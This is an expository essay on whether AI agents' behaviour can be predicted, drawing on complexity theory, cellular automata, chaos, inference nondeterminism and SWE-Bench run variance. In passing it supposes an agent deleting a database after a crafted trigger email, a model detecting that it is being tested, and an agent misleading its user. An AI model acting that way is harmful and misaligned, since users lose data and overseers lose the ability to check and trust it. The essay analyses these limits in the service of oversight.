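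Theorists have proved that the problem with five objects is as hard as any in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows with log n. If a TC0 circuit could solve it for lists of every length, TC0 would contain all of NC1. Most theorists believe that it does not, and so believe that no fixed-depth transformer can solve the problem in one pass. For models with a fixed number of bits, this conclusion doesn't rest on an unproven belief, because the problem has been proved to lie outside AC0.

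*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes the lack of strong lower bounds for general TC0 circuits as a central open problem. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that no one has even proved that TC0 and P differ. A proof that a problem lies outside TC0 has to rule out TC0 circuits of every fixed depth, including circuits nobody has thought of. Lance Fortnow describes a similar difficulty with P and NP in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A proof that they differ would have to show that, on certain search problems, "every possible set of weights would fail", as would every other efficient algorithm.

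Well-established beliefs in this field can be wrong. In autumn 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain searches must take. They then proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the proof. Neither result settles whether TC0 contains NC1, nor does any title in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of AI-written results in theoretical computer science and related fields from early October.

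Even if the belief about TC0 is right, the permutation problem has a shortcut. A helper can combine the first two instructions without knowing the row they will act on. For example, 21345 followed by 51234 has the same effect as the single instruction 52134. At the same time, a second helper can combine 13254 and 34512 into 25413. Combining the two results gives 24351, which turns A B C D E into B D C E A, as before. With enough helpers, each round halves the length of the list, so 1,000 instructions take 10 rounds and a million take 20. This doesn't reduce the total work, but it gives the answer much sooner than applying one instruction at a time.

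A transformer can use the same method if it has enough layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough for this problem and for all others that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve. By their construction, 32 layers can handle lists of up to 107 instructions, and 80 layers can handle about 440,000. The construction uses four more layers for each doubling of the list, so GPT-3's 96 layers would be enough for about seven million. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real model's maximum input, so an 80-layer model with that limit could, in principle, solve in a single pass any list that fits in its input.

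Some long calculations can be rearranged into a few rounds, so the theoretical limit on one pass still allows a great deal of unwritten reasoning. The limit is consistent with the AI Security Institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra can solve long mathematics problems without written working. Looped transformers can go further by repeating their layers more often for longer inputs. To solve the permutation problem for lists of every length, a model must add either layers or written tokens as the lists get longer, and it would need to add far fewer layers than tokens.

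### Problems that seem to need their steps

Other problems are more likely to lack such a shortcut. One is the circuit value problem, where the task is to find a circuit's output from a description of the circuit and its input bits. The obvious method is to compute the gates one after another. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can do this for any circuit of T gates by writing about T tokens, although it may need different weights for different input lengths.

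The circuit value problem is P-complete, meaning that it is in P and that a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P. "Fast" here means that the number of rounds grows no faster than some fixed power of log n, and the number of helpers no faster than some fixed power of n. The permutation problem has such a method. Most theorists doubt that every problem in P does, since any efficient computation, however sequential it looked, could then be rearranged into a small number of rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal name other P-complete problems, including a form of logical deduction in which several known facts together imply a new one. An agent that draws a long series of conclusions from its notes might be doing something like this.

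P-completeness would still allow useful shortcuts, including ones that save resources other than time. A method that reduced n rounds to √n, such as a million to a thousand, would not contradict it, because √n grows much faster than any power of log n. Nor would a method that saved memory. Shalunov, in *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, proved that a computer can evaluate a circuit of s gates with memory proportional to √(s log s), building on a similar result by Ryan Williams for Turing machines. Predicting a long computation may therefore take far less memory than recording all its steps, but this does not mean the prediction can finish sooner than the computation.

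### Runs without a limit and runs with one

If there is no limit on how much a model can write, some questions about its behaviour have no general method of solution. The classic example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it in every case. A common version of the argument supposes that such a program, H, exists. One could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. If it does, D runs forever, and if it doesn't, D stops. Given its own text, D would therefore stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible, so H cannot exist.

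The same limit applies to a transformer with an unbounded chain of thought, because it can simulate any Turing machine. For some transformers, no method can determine for every prompt whether the model will ever finish its answer. This is also true of other questions about what a model will do. For example, if a model simulates a program and deletes a file only when the program stops, a method that could always predict the deletion could also solve the halting problem.

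Real agents, however, don't run without limit. Developers cap the number of turns, models accept a limited amount of text, and budgets run out. If a run is limited to N tokens, we can always find out whether the model deletes the file by simulating the run for all N tokens.

The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems can be solved in a given number of steps but not in far fewer. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the first version in 1965. A later version, for ordinary Turing machines, states that if g(n) grows faster than f(n) log f(n), some problem can be solved in about g(n) steps but not in f(n) steps. (A machine must be able to compute g quickly enough to use it as a clock, as it can with n² and n³.) For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n² steps. Unlike the results about TC0 and P-completeness, this theorem doesn't depend on any unproved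 conjecture.

Its proof adds a time limit to Turing's argument. The program D now receives the text of a program M, runs M on that text until the limit is reached, and gives the opposite answer if M finishes. Any sufficiently fast program does finish, so no such program can give the same answers as D on every input. D needs only slightly more time than the limit.

Together with Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, this is the strongest support complexity theory gives for the second half of the claim. A transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine with about t tokens. For some tasks, then, a transformer can reach the right answer with about n³ tokens, but no method can always predict that answer in n² steps, whether the predictor is another neural network, a human mathematician following fixed rules or an ordinary program.

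Even so, the predictor may need much less computation than the model. A transformer that imitates a Turing machine performs a full forward pass for each step of the machine, which takes well over a hundred billion operations for a model the size of GPT-3. A small program that followed the machine's rules directly would need only a few operations per step. The computation for attention also grows with the text, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so t tokens take roughly t² comparisons. Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound on the time needed to simulate the model also grows roughly as t². The theorem rules out predictors that need far fewer than t steps, but it allows one that takes about t steps and avoids almost all the computation of running the model. Building such a predictor would require knowing which procedure the model was following, which is the kind of knowledge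 interpretability researchers seek.

A developer faces a different difficulty in finding out whether any possible input would lead to a harmful action. Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Suppose an agent will delete a database if it receives an email that names 300 such users. Predicting how the agent will respond to a particular email is easy, because it only requires checking whether 44,850 pairs of users are friends. Finding out whether any email could trigger the deletion requires knowing whether such a group exists, and no known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

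Problems like this, in which a proposed solution is easy to check but may be hard to find, make up the class NP. If P and NP differ, as most theorists believe, no efficient method can answer all questions of this form. The difficulty can arise even with a single forward pass, because all 44,850 checks can take place at the same time, so a circuit of fixed depth can do them. Wolfram's view that one pass is too shallow to be unpredictable is therefore plausible for a known input, but it does not extend to what a model might do on some input nobody has tried.

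### From theorems to working agents

These are mostly theorems about worst cases. A problem lies outside a class if every method in the class fails on some inputs, even if one method succeeds on nearly all of them. Fortnow points out that P and NP could differ even if existing software worked well on the problems people care about. The time hierarchy theorem is an extreme case, because its proof constructs a task specifically so that faster programs fail on it. Nobody has shown that repairing auth.ts, or any other ordinary agent task, resembles that constructed task.

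The theorems also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and their effects may appear only at sizes that no one will ever meet. For example, OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by finding an algorithm that is eventually faster than the hypothesis allowed. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version which achieves the main result tries every possibility on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the shortcut has no practical use. A theoretical limit can also have no effect in practice, as when a model with 80 layers can still handle every list of permutations that it can read.

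The proofs that a transformer can solve a problem rely on weights that a mathematician has chosen, and training may never find those weights. Experiments with small models suggest that the theory is still a reasonable guide to what trained transformers compute. Li and colleagues trained transformers on modular addition, composing permutations, repeated squaring and the circuit value problem. One layer was enough for the simplest form of modular addition. On the other three tasks, models without a chain of thought either needed many layers or failed, while models with a chain of thought succeeded once they had a few layers. In experiments from 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal likewise found that the number of layers a model needed to learn certain problems grew with log n, which is consistent with the proofs. In both sets of experiments, the researchers trained the models specifically to solve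 artificial tasks with exact answers. The results do not show how many of the thousands of tokens in an agent's run depend on each other in this way.

Someone who wants to predict a transformer is also not bound by its limits. Even if a language model cannot compute the final row of a million permutations in one pass, a program of a few lines can do so in about a second. An agent's developer can use such programs, larger models or a lot of parallel hardware. Only results such as the time hierarchy theorem apply to all of these tools.

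The theorems also assume that the model has its whole input at the start, whereas an agent receives new input whenever a tool returns a result. The shortcut for permutations requires the full list of instructions. If each instruction arrived only after the agent had reported the current row, a predictor could not combine the instructions in advance, however few rounds the calculation took.

The TC0 result supports the first half of the claim less than it may seem to. It limits how many sequential steps one pass can take, but not how long a description of the pass must be. In the proofs, the input grows while the model stays the same, so the number of weights counts as a constant, however large it is.

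## Whether a process without shortcuts is unpredictable

Nobody has shown that an ordinary agent run lacks a computational shortcut. Even if many runs do lack one, a developer might still be able to predict something about them. How much the developer can predict depends on what irreducibility means and on what they want to know.

### Wolfram's definition and the evidence for it

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting its behaviour takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". Even a forecaster with all the relevant information would need to do this much computation.

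Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates the opposite case with a bacterium that divides in two every generation. Finding the population after n generations by adding the new bacteria one at a time takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions. Doubling the total once per generation takes only n operations, and calculating 2ⁿ by repeated squaring takes fewer still, with 14 multiplications for 1,000 generations.

Rule 30 seems to have no such formula. Finding the millionth cell in its middle column by following the rule requires updating about half a trillion cells. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about this column. One is whether finding the nth cell always takes at least about n operations. Another is whether the column ever begins to repeat, which would make the rest of it easy to predict. The first billion cells do not repeat, but later ones might. *Diagonal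 Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (September 2026) still treats the question about effort as open, so the irreducibility of Wolfram's favourite example remains a conjecture.

It is also unclear how much computation a method must save to count as a shortcut. A method that took n^1.5 operations would find the millionth cell with a billion operations instead of half a trillion, but that is still more than n. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006) calls the definition "somewhat loose" because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer. A shortcut may also go undiscovered for a long time. Wolfram recounts that until the 1990s people assumed that finding the nth digit of π required finding all the digits before it. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered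 a method that doesn't require them, although it still takes at least about n operations.

Wolfram's general argument concerns universal systems, which can imitate any other computation. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, another rule for a row of black and white cells, is universal. Wolfram argues that no predictor can always outrun such a system, because the system could imitate the predictor and would then have to outrun itself. This argument ignores the extra steps that imitation takes. If the system needs 50 steps to imitate one step of the predictor, the argument rules out a predictor that is a hundred times as fast as the system, but not one that is ten times as fast. The argument also applies only to predictors that succeed from every starting state.

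*The Slowdown Theorem* (Gorard, 2018) proves irreducibility for one idealised physical system, a Turing machine connected to an experiment in which a particle bounces off a sharp wedge. Wolfram extends the idea to nature at large through his unproved Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds, roughly, that almost every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other's. He concludes that hardly any behaviour that looks complex to people will ever have an easy theory. He also suspects that human trains of thought are irreducible even though each step follows definite rules, which closely resembles the claim about language models.

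### Why chaos is a different problem

Chaos is easy to confuse with irreducibility. In a chaotic process, a tiny difference in the starting state grows until it dominates the result, but the process may still have a shortcut. A standard example is the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). If x = sin²θ, then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ),

so each step simply doubles the angle θ. The value after n steps is therefore

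xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀).

Suppose the starting angle is π/7, which makes x₀ about 0.188. The next values are 0.611 and 0.950, and then the sequence returns to 0.188 because sin² repeats every π. After a million steps the angle is 2^1,000,000 × π/7. Dividing 2^1,000,000 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, so we can tell that the value is sin²(2π/7), or 0.611, without computing the 999,999 values in between.

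Suppose someone has measured the starting value to only five decimal places, as 0.18826. The true value is about five millionths lower. The error in the angle doubles at every step, and after 18 steps the true value is again 0.188 while the formula gives 0.752. Measuring one more decimal place extends the forecast by only about three steps, since ten is roughly 2 to the power 3.3. The formula saves the work of computing each step, but the precision of the measurement still limits how far ahead it can forecast.

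Someone with a rough starting value can still make other predictions. No value exceeds 1, and for almost every start, the long-run share of values below c is (2/π) arcsin √c, so about 20% of values fall below 0.1.

Better measurement makes a chaotic process easier to predict, but an irreducible process has no shortcut even when the forecaster knows its starting state perfectly. A process can be irreducible without being chaotic. A digital computer corrects small disturbances in its voltages, but it may be running a program that has no shortcut. Fixing the seed, the arithmetic and the environment of an agent's run removes the problem of sensitivity, but it does not create a shortcut where none exists.

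### From irreducibility to pessimism about AI

In *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), Peter S. Park argued that irreducibility makes mechanistic interpretability an unreliable basis for a safety plan. He starts by claiming that large neural networks are more like the products of evolution than the systems of physics or mathematics, and that biology is therefore the best guide to how predictable they will be. He then cites the ecologist Brian Beckage and colleagues, who argue that ecosystems are often irreducible because nobody can list in advance all the features of an environment that will matter to a species, many species interact, and organisms create conditions that did not exist before.

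Park thinks all three reasons will plausibly apply to an advanced AI agent and its surroundings. If so, the most efficient way to predict what the agent will do in an environment is to run it in exactly that environment, not to study its internal data. He concludes that a detailed causal understanding of such a model would take an unrealistic amount of time and computation. As a warning, he cites the $1.6 billion Human Brain Project, which he considers a failed attempt to simulate a brain.

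Park expects coarse models, which leave out most of the detail, to make reliable but limited predictions, such as whether an effect will grow or shrink when conditions change. He therefore prefers simple safety measures, such as restricting the actions an agent can take.

The analogy with ecosystems is the weakest part of this argument. Beckage and colleagues gave reasons to expect irreducibility in ecosystems but did not prove it, and extending the argument from forests to neural networks adds uncertainty. A developer can also copy a model, restart it from an earlier state and record its full state, none of which an ecologist can do with a forest. Park grants that researchers have much better access to a network than to a brain, but expects this to speed up their work only moderately.

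The Human Brain Project is also a poor example for Park's purpose. An irreducible system can still be predicted by simulating it, and the project was trying to build a simulation. Irreducibility alone therefore cannot explain the project's difficulties. Park quotes critics at the time who called the plan premature and objected that its managers had sidelined the scientists who study thought and behaviour.

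Interpretability can also be useful without predicting a whole run. Researchers might learn from a model's activations that it has detected a test without being able to predict what it will write a thousand tokens later. Park's argument is mainly a reason to doubt that researchers can deduce an agent's full behaviour from its weights.

### The standards that irreducibility rules out

Tabatabaei Ghomi, a philosopher of science, argues that irreducibility implies unpredictability only by standards that no science meets. Wolfram's definition of irreducibility is vague, so Tabatabaei Ghomi considers several ways to make it precise and asks what each would rule out.

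- Irreducibility might be a case of the halting problem. Then no single method can predict the result for every program and every input. But several methods could each work for a broad range of cases, so this reading excludes only prediction in all cases.
- It might mean that no other method has a lower rate of growth in running time. This guarantees an advantage only as the number of steps grows towards infinity. In the example of the bacteria, a wasteful version of the doubling method can have the same rate of growth as the efficient version and always take longer. Up to ten generations, it even takes longer than adding the bacteria one by one.
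- It might mean that prediction is NP-hard, which is to say at least as hard as every problem in NP. Finding the shortest tour of 100 towns is a problem of this kind, and an exact solution could take longer than the universe would allow. Fast methods nevertheless find tours that are nearly as short, so this reading excludes only exact answers.

The rest of the argument is that scientific predictions never meet such standards. Measurements contain errors, models apply under limited conditions, and no forecast extends forever. If predictions had to be perfect, even astronomers could not make them. Irreducibility is therefore compatible with every kind of prediction that scientists make.

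To show that prediction comes in degrees, Tabatabaei Ghomi uses the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters developed:

B = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²,

where n is the number of forecasts, pᵢⱼ is the probability that forecast i gave to outcome j, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 2. Suppose it rains on ten days in a row, and two forecasters each predict rain on six of them. The one who is 60% confident every day scores 0.48, and the one who is 90% confident scores 0.66. Giving rain a 50% chance every day would score 0.5, so the cautious forecaster's predictions are slightly better than no information and the overconfident forecaster's are worse.

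This argument shows that an agent's unpredictability does not follow from irreducibility alone. It does not show that useful predictions are available, since a process may be hard to predict even roughly. Some safety requirements also set the standard that Tabatabaei Ghomi considers excessive. For example, a guarantee that an agent will never delete a customer's database has to cover all cases.

### Predicting a simplified version

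Physicists routinely predict the overall behavior of systems whose details they can't predict. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10²⁵ air molecules. Each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the pressure in the room still follows a simple law. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for similar simplifications in the 256 elementary cellular automata, the family of rules that includes Rule 30, and first reported the results in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004).

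Their procedure, called coarse-graining, combines neighbouring cells into blocks of N and gives each block a single colour. If A is the original rule, P is the way of colouring the blocks and B is a rule for the simplified row, they require that

P(Aᴺ(row)) = B(P(row))

for every possible row. In words, running A for N steps and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and then running B for one step. A forecaster who cares only about the simplified row can then use B and ignore the details.

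One of their examples is Rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. It makes a cell black if the cell and both its neighbours are black, or if the cell is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The researchers grouped the cells in threes and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. In the table below, 1 is black, and all the cells to either side start white.

| Steps of Rule 146 | Cells, in blocks of three | Simplified row |
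|---|---|---|
| 0 | 010 111 111 111 111 111 001 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 000 000 111 111 111 010 000 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 6 | 010 101 010 111 000 000 000 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |

The simplified row follows Rule 128, under which a block stays black only if both its neighbours are black. A stretch of black blocks therefore loses one block at each end every three steps, and one can calculate, without running either rule, when the stretch will disappear. In this example the last black block disappears at step nine. Rule 128 gives no information about the scattered black cells that remain.

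Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules. It is less certain that they made an irreducible system predictable, because nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 was the only rule they had such a proof for, and the simple description they found for it is trivial. Rule 110 can never produce the sequence 01010, so any copy in the starting row disappears and does not return. They colour a block black if it contains that sequence and white otherwise, so every block is white after one round.

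Israeli and Goldenfeld later found a less trivial case in a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. The designers had left part of its rule unspecified. By completing the rule in a particular way, Israeli and Goldenfeld could simplify the automaton to one with four colours in which every cell keeps its colour. The simplified version captures three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the more complicated activity around them.

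Goldenfeld concluded that irreducibility "is not the right way to measure complexity", according to the American Physical Society's news report on the work. APS also reported that Wolfram found the paper useful but not very surprising, which is consistent with his view that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility. The two sides differ mainly over how often those pockets include what people want to know.

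Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched for ways to simplify one elementary rule to another, using blocks of up to seven cells. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to colour seven-cell blocks, so their algorithm abandons a colouring as soon as it breaks the condition. They found 56 new simplifications, but every attempt to simplify sixteen of the rules, including Rule 30, failed. Tabatabaei Ghomi therefore goes further than the evidence in writing that irreducibility, however one defines it, disappears under a coarse description.

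### What follows for an agent's run

Irreducibility most directly limits the prediction of an agent's exact actions. If the repair of auth.ts has no shortcut, nobody can quickly work out every command the agent will run and every character of code it will write. Parts of the run may still be easy to predict, just as the left edge of Rule 30's pattern is regular while the middle looks random.

Asking for less information does not by itself make prediction easier. Whether Rule 30's millionth middle cell is black is a yes-or-no question, and nobody knows an easy way to answer it. Whether the tests pass at the end of an agent's run is also a yes-or-no question, but it is easier to predict than the whole run only if the details that the forecaster ignores have little effect on the answer. Irreducibility does not settle whether they do. Those details could matter little if every sensible approach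 leads to a working repair. They would matter a lot if one word determined which file the agent searched and the agent never recovered from a bad choice, as happened in the pair of Django runs that Bjarnason and colleagues published.

The lack of a shortcut is an even weaker objection to forecasting rates. In Rule 30's middle column, 500,768 of the first million cells are black, as are 500,025,038 of the first billion. Someone who counted the first million could have forecast the share in the first billion to within a tenth of a percentage point, without being able to predict any individual new cell. Wolfram's remaining prize question is whether the share tends to exactly half, which nobody has proved. Forecasts of an agent's behaviour have a further weakness because users can give the agent new kinds of task, whereas Rule 30 never changes.

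Irreducibility and the halting problem matter most for guarantees that an agent will never cross some limit, because such guarantees have to cover every case. They rule out a general method for checking every limit on every system, but they allow proofs about particular limits. The result about Rule 110 is trivial as a description of the automaton, but it proves that a universal system will never produce a certain sequence. A software block on deleting files gives a similar guarantee, but nobody is close to a comparable proof that an agent will never mislead its user.

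Whether outcomes and rates can be predicted depends heavily on whether the system has a coarse description that covers what the developer cares about. There is no general theory of which systems have one. Rule 146 and Rule 30 are equally short and both look random, but Rule 146 has a simple coarse description, and no one has found any for Rule 30. Israeli and Goldenfeld had to search rule by rule, and a failed search did not prove that no description existed. They also found that a system allows only certain simplifications, so an observer can choose among those but cannot invent others.

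An agent is unlikely to satisfy their equation exactly, but a developer could accept a description that is usually right. The description might include which file the agent is editing, how many tests fail and whether the agent has found the cause. Researchers can test it by taking many runs that match on all three points and checking whether they tend to end the same way. If they don't, the description has left out something that affects the outcome.

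## Experiments that repeat a run or change it slightly

The simplest experiment on an agent is to give it the same task twice and compare the two runs. Some arithmetic shows how easily long runs come to differ. Suppose that each token has a 0.1% chance of differing between two runs that have matched so far. The chance that the runs still match after 10,000 tokens is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about once in 22,000 tries. Half of all pairs would split within the first 693 tokens. For 99% of pairs to match to the end, the chance per token would have to be one in a million.

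In practice, the chance of a match varies greatly from token to token. The second half of a long word is often nearly certain, while several tokens may be plausible at the start of a new sentence. A few uncertain tokens are enough to make two runs differ. If 14 of the 10,000 tokens each have two equally likely options and all the others are certain, the runs match once in 16,384 tries on average. This calculation covers only whether the text is identical, not whether the outcome is the same.

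### Why runs differ at temperature zero

At temperature zero, rounding errors can still change which of two almost equally likely tokens a model picks, as in the example of "know" and "have", because rounding depends on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that this order changes because the number of requests a server processes together keeps changing. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same answers. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes in order to parallel processing, in which the order of operations can depend on how the chip schedules its work. Horace He and colleagues call this explanation incomplete, because the software for a forward pass normally avoids operations whose order depends on timing.

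Suppose the model has to add up 100 numbers for each request. When the batch is large, each core of the chip can compute one request's entire sum. That would leave most cores idle in a small batch, so the software may split each sum into five groups of 20, give the groups to different cores, and then add the five subtotals. Splitting the sums is faster, but it changes the rounding.

The effect on the text can be large. *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Lu, 2025) reports a Thinking Machines test that sampled Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The samples included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times, so fewer than 8% of pairs of samples matched.

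The company's remedy is batch-invariant software, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The software produced the same text every time, according to a discussion of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's community forum. In one test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 seconds with the new software.

Batch invariance makes runs repeatable only on the same hardware and software, since another type of chip may round differently. To measure how much such changes matter, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights at temperature zero in 12 configurations, which combined two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. They also compared three number formats. The table shows how much the results of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied across the configurations. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition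 math problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Number format | Binary digits in the fraction | Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 | Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 | Average standard deviation of answer length, AIME'24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 7 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 (16 bits) | 10 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 (32 bits) | 23 | 0 | 0.12 points | 0 |

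The standard deviation is as high as 9 points in large part because there are so few problems, each worth 3.3 points. It would also have been about 9 points if a coin toss had decided whether each answer was right.

On MATH500, which is more informative, the wording of answers was much less stable than their correctness. With BF16, more than 90% of the answers differed in wording between configurations, but accuracy varied by only about one point. Accuracy would vary by about that much if the model had an even chance of solving each of around a hundred problems and always solved or always failed each of the other four hundred.

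With FP32, only 2.2% of the MATH500 answers diverged. But FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

Even if a run is repeatable, someone has to carry it out once before its outcome is known, but repeatability does make simulation more useful for prediction. The developer from the earlier example can try the repair of auth.ts on a copy of the project and see exactly what the agent will do to the original, as long as the file, the request and the rest of the environment stay the same.

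### A small disturbance inside the model

Rounding errors are accidental, which makes them awkward for studying sensitivity. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) instead added disturbances whose size they controlled. They used a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights and always took the most probable token. They added small random amounts to the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's words inside the model, without changing the words themselves. Then they compared the disturbed runs with each other.

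Within a single forward pass, the difference grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, its size was proportional to r^0.993, where r is the size of the original disturbance, so doubling the disturbance almost exactly doubled the difference. This held except when the disturbance was so small that rounding errors were larger. A second model, with 3.8 billion weights, behaved the same way within a single pass.

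This is only limited support for a compact description of the forward pass, because almost any smooth function responds in proportion to a small enough change. The exponent shows that these disturbances were small enough, but the strength of the response can differ for every prompt, and finding it requires running or analysing the model.

Over many passes, the response was far from proportional to the change. In about 90% of the pairs, both runs began with the same tokens, and the difference was only in the activations, where it sometimes shrank. Eventually it grew large enough to change which token the model chose, and the two texts then diverged rapidly.

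The jump occurs because the software has to choose one token or the other. If "know" leads "have" by six percentage points, a disturbance that shifts each probability by a hundredth of a point doesn't change the text. If the lead is smaller than the shift, the same disturbance swaps the words, and every later pass then processes a different text.

Physicists usually describe sensitivity of this kind with a Lyapunov exponent, λ, which is the rate at which a tiny difference grows. If d(t) is the difference after t steps, then

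d(t) ≈ d(0) e^(λt).

A positive exponent is the standard sign of chaos. In the logistic map, each step doubles the error in the angle, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. Forecasters can also use a reliable exponent to estimate how far ahead they can predict. At 0.69 per step, an error of one millionth grows to 1 in about 20 steps.

Jaca and colleagues found strong sensitivity and a resemblance to chaotic systems in the language model, but they could not obtain a reliable exponent for calculating how far ahead a run is predictable. The formula describes smooth growth, and it generally fitted poorly because the measured differences grew in jumps. The estimates were negative while the two runs had the same tokens and became positive once a token differed. The researchers conclude that the discrete tokens prevent a robust overall estimate, and they also use a simpler measure, the number of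 tokens before the first difference.

The results of Yuan and colleagues also suggest that differences between runs do not grow smoothly. FP32 keeps 16 more binary digits than BF16. If differences doubled with every token, as they do with every step of the logistic map, the extra digits would delay a split by only 16 tokens. But with FP32, nearly 98% of the MATH500 answers stayed identical to the end. This makes sense if a run splits only when a disturbance exceeds the top token's lead over the next one, because smaller disturbances would then change the top token less often.

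Jaca and colleagues also tested how a disturbance in the prompt reaches later tokens by limiting each token's attention to the most recent w tokens. When w was 1, the disturbance could not spread and the runs never diverged. With a very small window, they diverged almost at once. With a medium window, they could stay identical indefinitely, because the disturbed prompt passed out of reach before it changed any token. With a large window, the prompt stayed within reach and the runs diverged after a delay. The experiment supports the view that attention carries the disturbance forward, although the exact pattern depended on the disturbance's size.

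Finally, the researchers compared the meanings of whole sentences, using a separate model that converts each sentence into a list of numbers. By this measure, the texts usually drifted apart more gradually, so a changed word did not immediately lead to a different subject. Jaca and colleagues infer that the model does not determine in advance what it will write much later. That goes beyond the evidence, since a model could have a plan and abandon it when the wording changes. Their experiments on generated text also cover only one small model, which used no tools.

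### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues studied agents that do use tools. They combined each of three models with each of two scaffolds, the ordinary software that runs the agent loop. Each combination attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend. Each task asks the agent to resolve a problem reported in a real software project, and automated tests check the result. This produced 60,000 trajectories, averaging about 31 tool calls each.

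The runs split very early. For the model DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the first difference came at a median of token 5 at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and token 56 at temperature zero. The corresponding medians for Qwen3-32B were 9 and 32. If the chance of a split were the same at every token, DeepSWE-preview's medians would imply a chance per token of about 13% at the recommended temperature and 1.2% at zero, both well above the 0.1% used in the opening calculation.

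An early split may not matter. One run might begin with "Let me look at" and the other with "I'll look at" before both open the same file. The two Django runs that split at token 94 and ended in opposite outcomes show that a small difference can matter, but Bjarnason and colleagues did not measure how often the first split affects the outcome. They expect longer tasks to amplify the variation, which is plausible, but they did not compare tasks of different lengths.

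The average scores were much more stable than the trajectories. The best and worst of the ten passes through the 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and the temperature. For example, Qwen3-32B in the more elaborate scaffold solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks in each pass at temperature zero. The standard deviation between passes never exceeded 1.8 points, even though the runs had usually diverged within the first few dozen tokens.

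Averaging over many tasks is enough to explain this stability. If an agent had an independent 34.4% chance on each of 500 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of

√(0.344 × 0.656 / 500) ≈ 2.1 percentage points,

even though nobody could predict any individual result. That is more than the 1.5 points measured for DeepSWE-preview, which had this average in the more elaborate scaffold.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores more stable. In the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's standard deviation was 1.0 point at both temperatures, but its average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero. The change did not significantly affect the average score of Devstral-2, the largest of the three models. A developer who chooses temperature zero for predictability may therefore get a worse agent whose scores vary just as much.

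Two other measures show how results vary on the same task. Pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the estimated chance that all k succeed. If an agent makes m attempts at each of N tasks and succeeds cᵢ times on task i, then

pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)],

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k),

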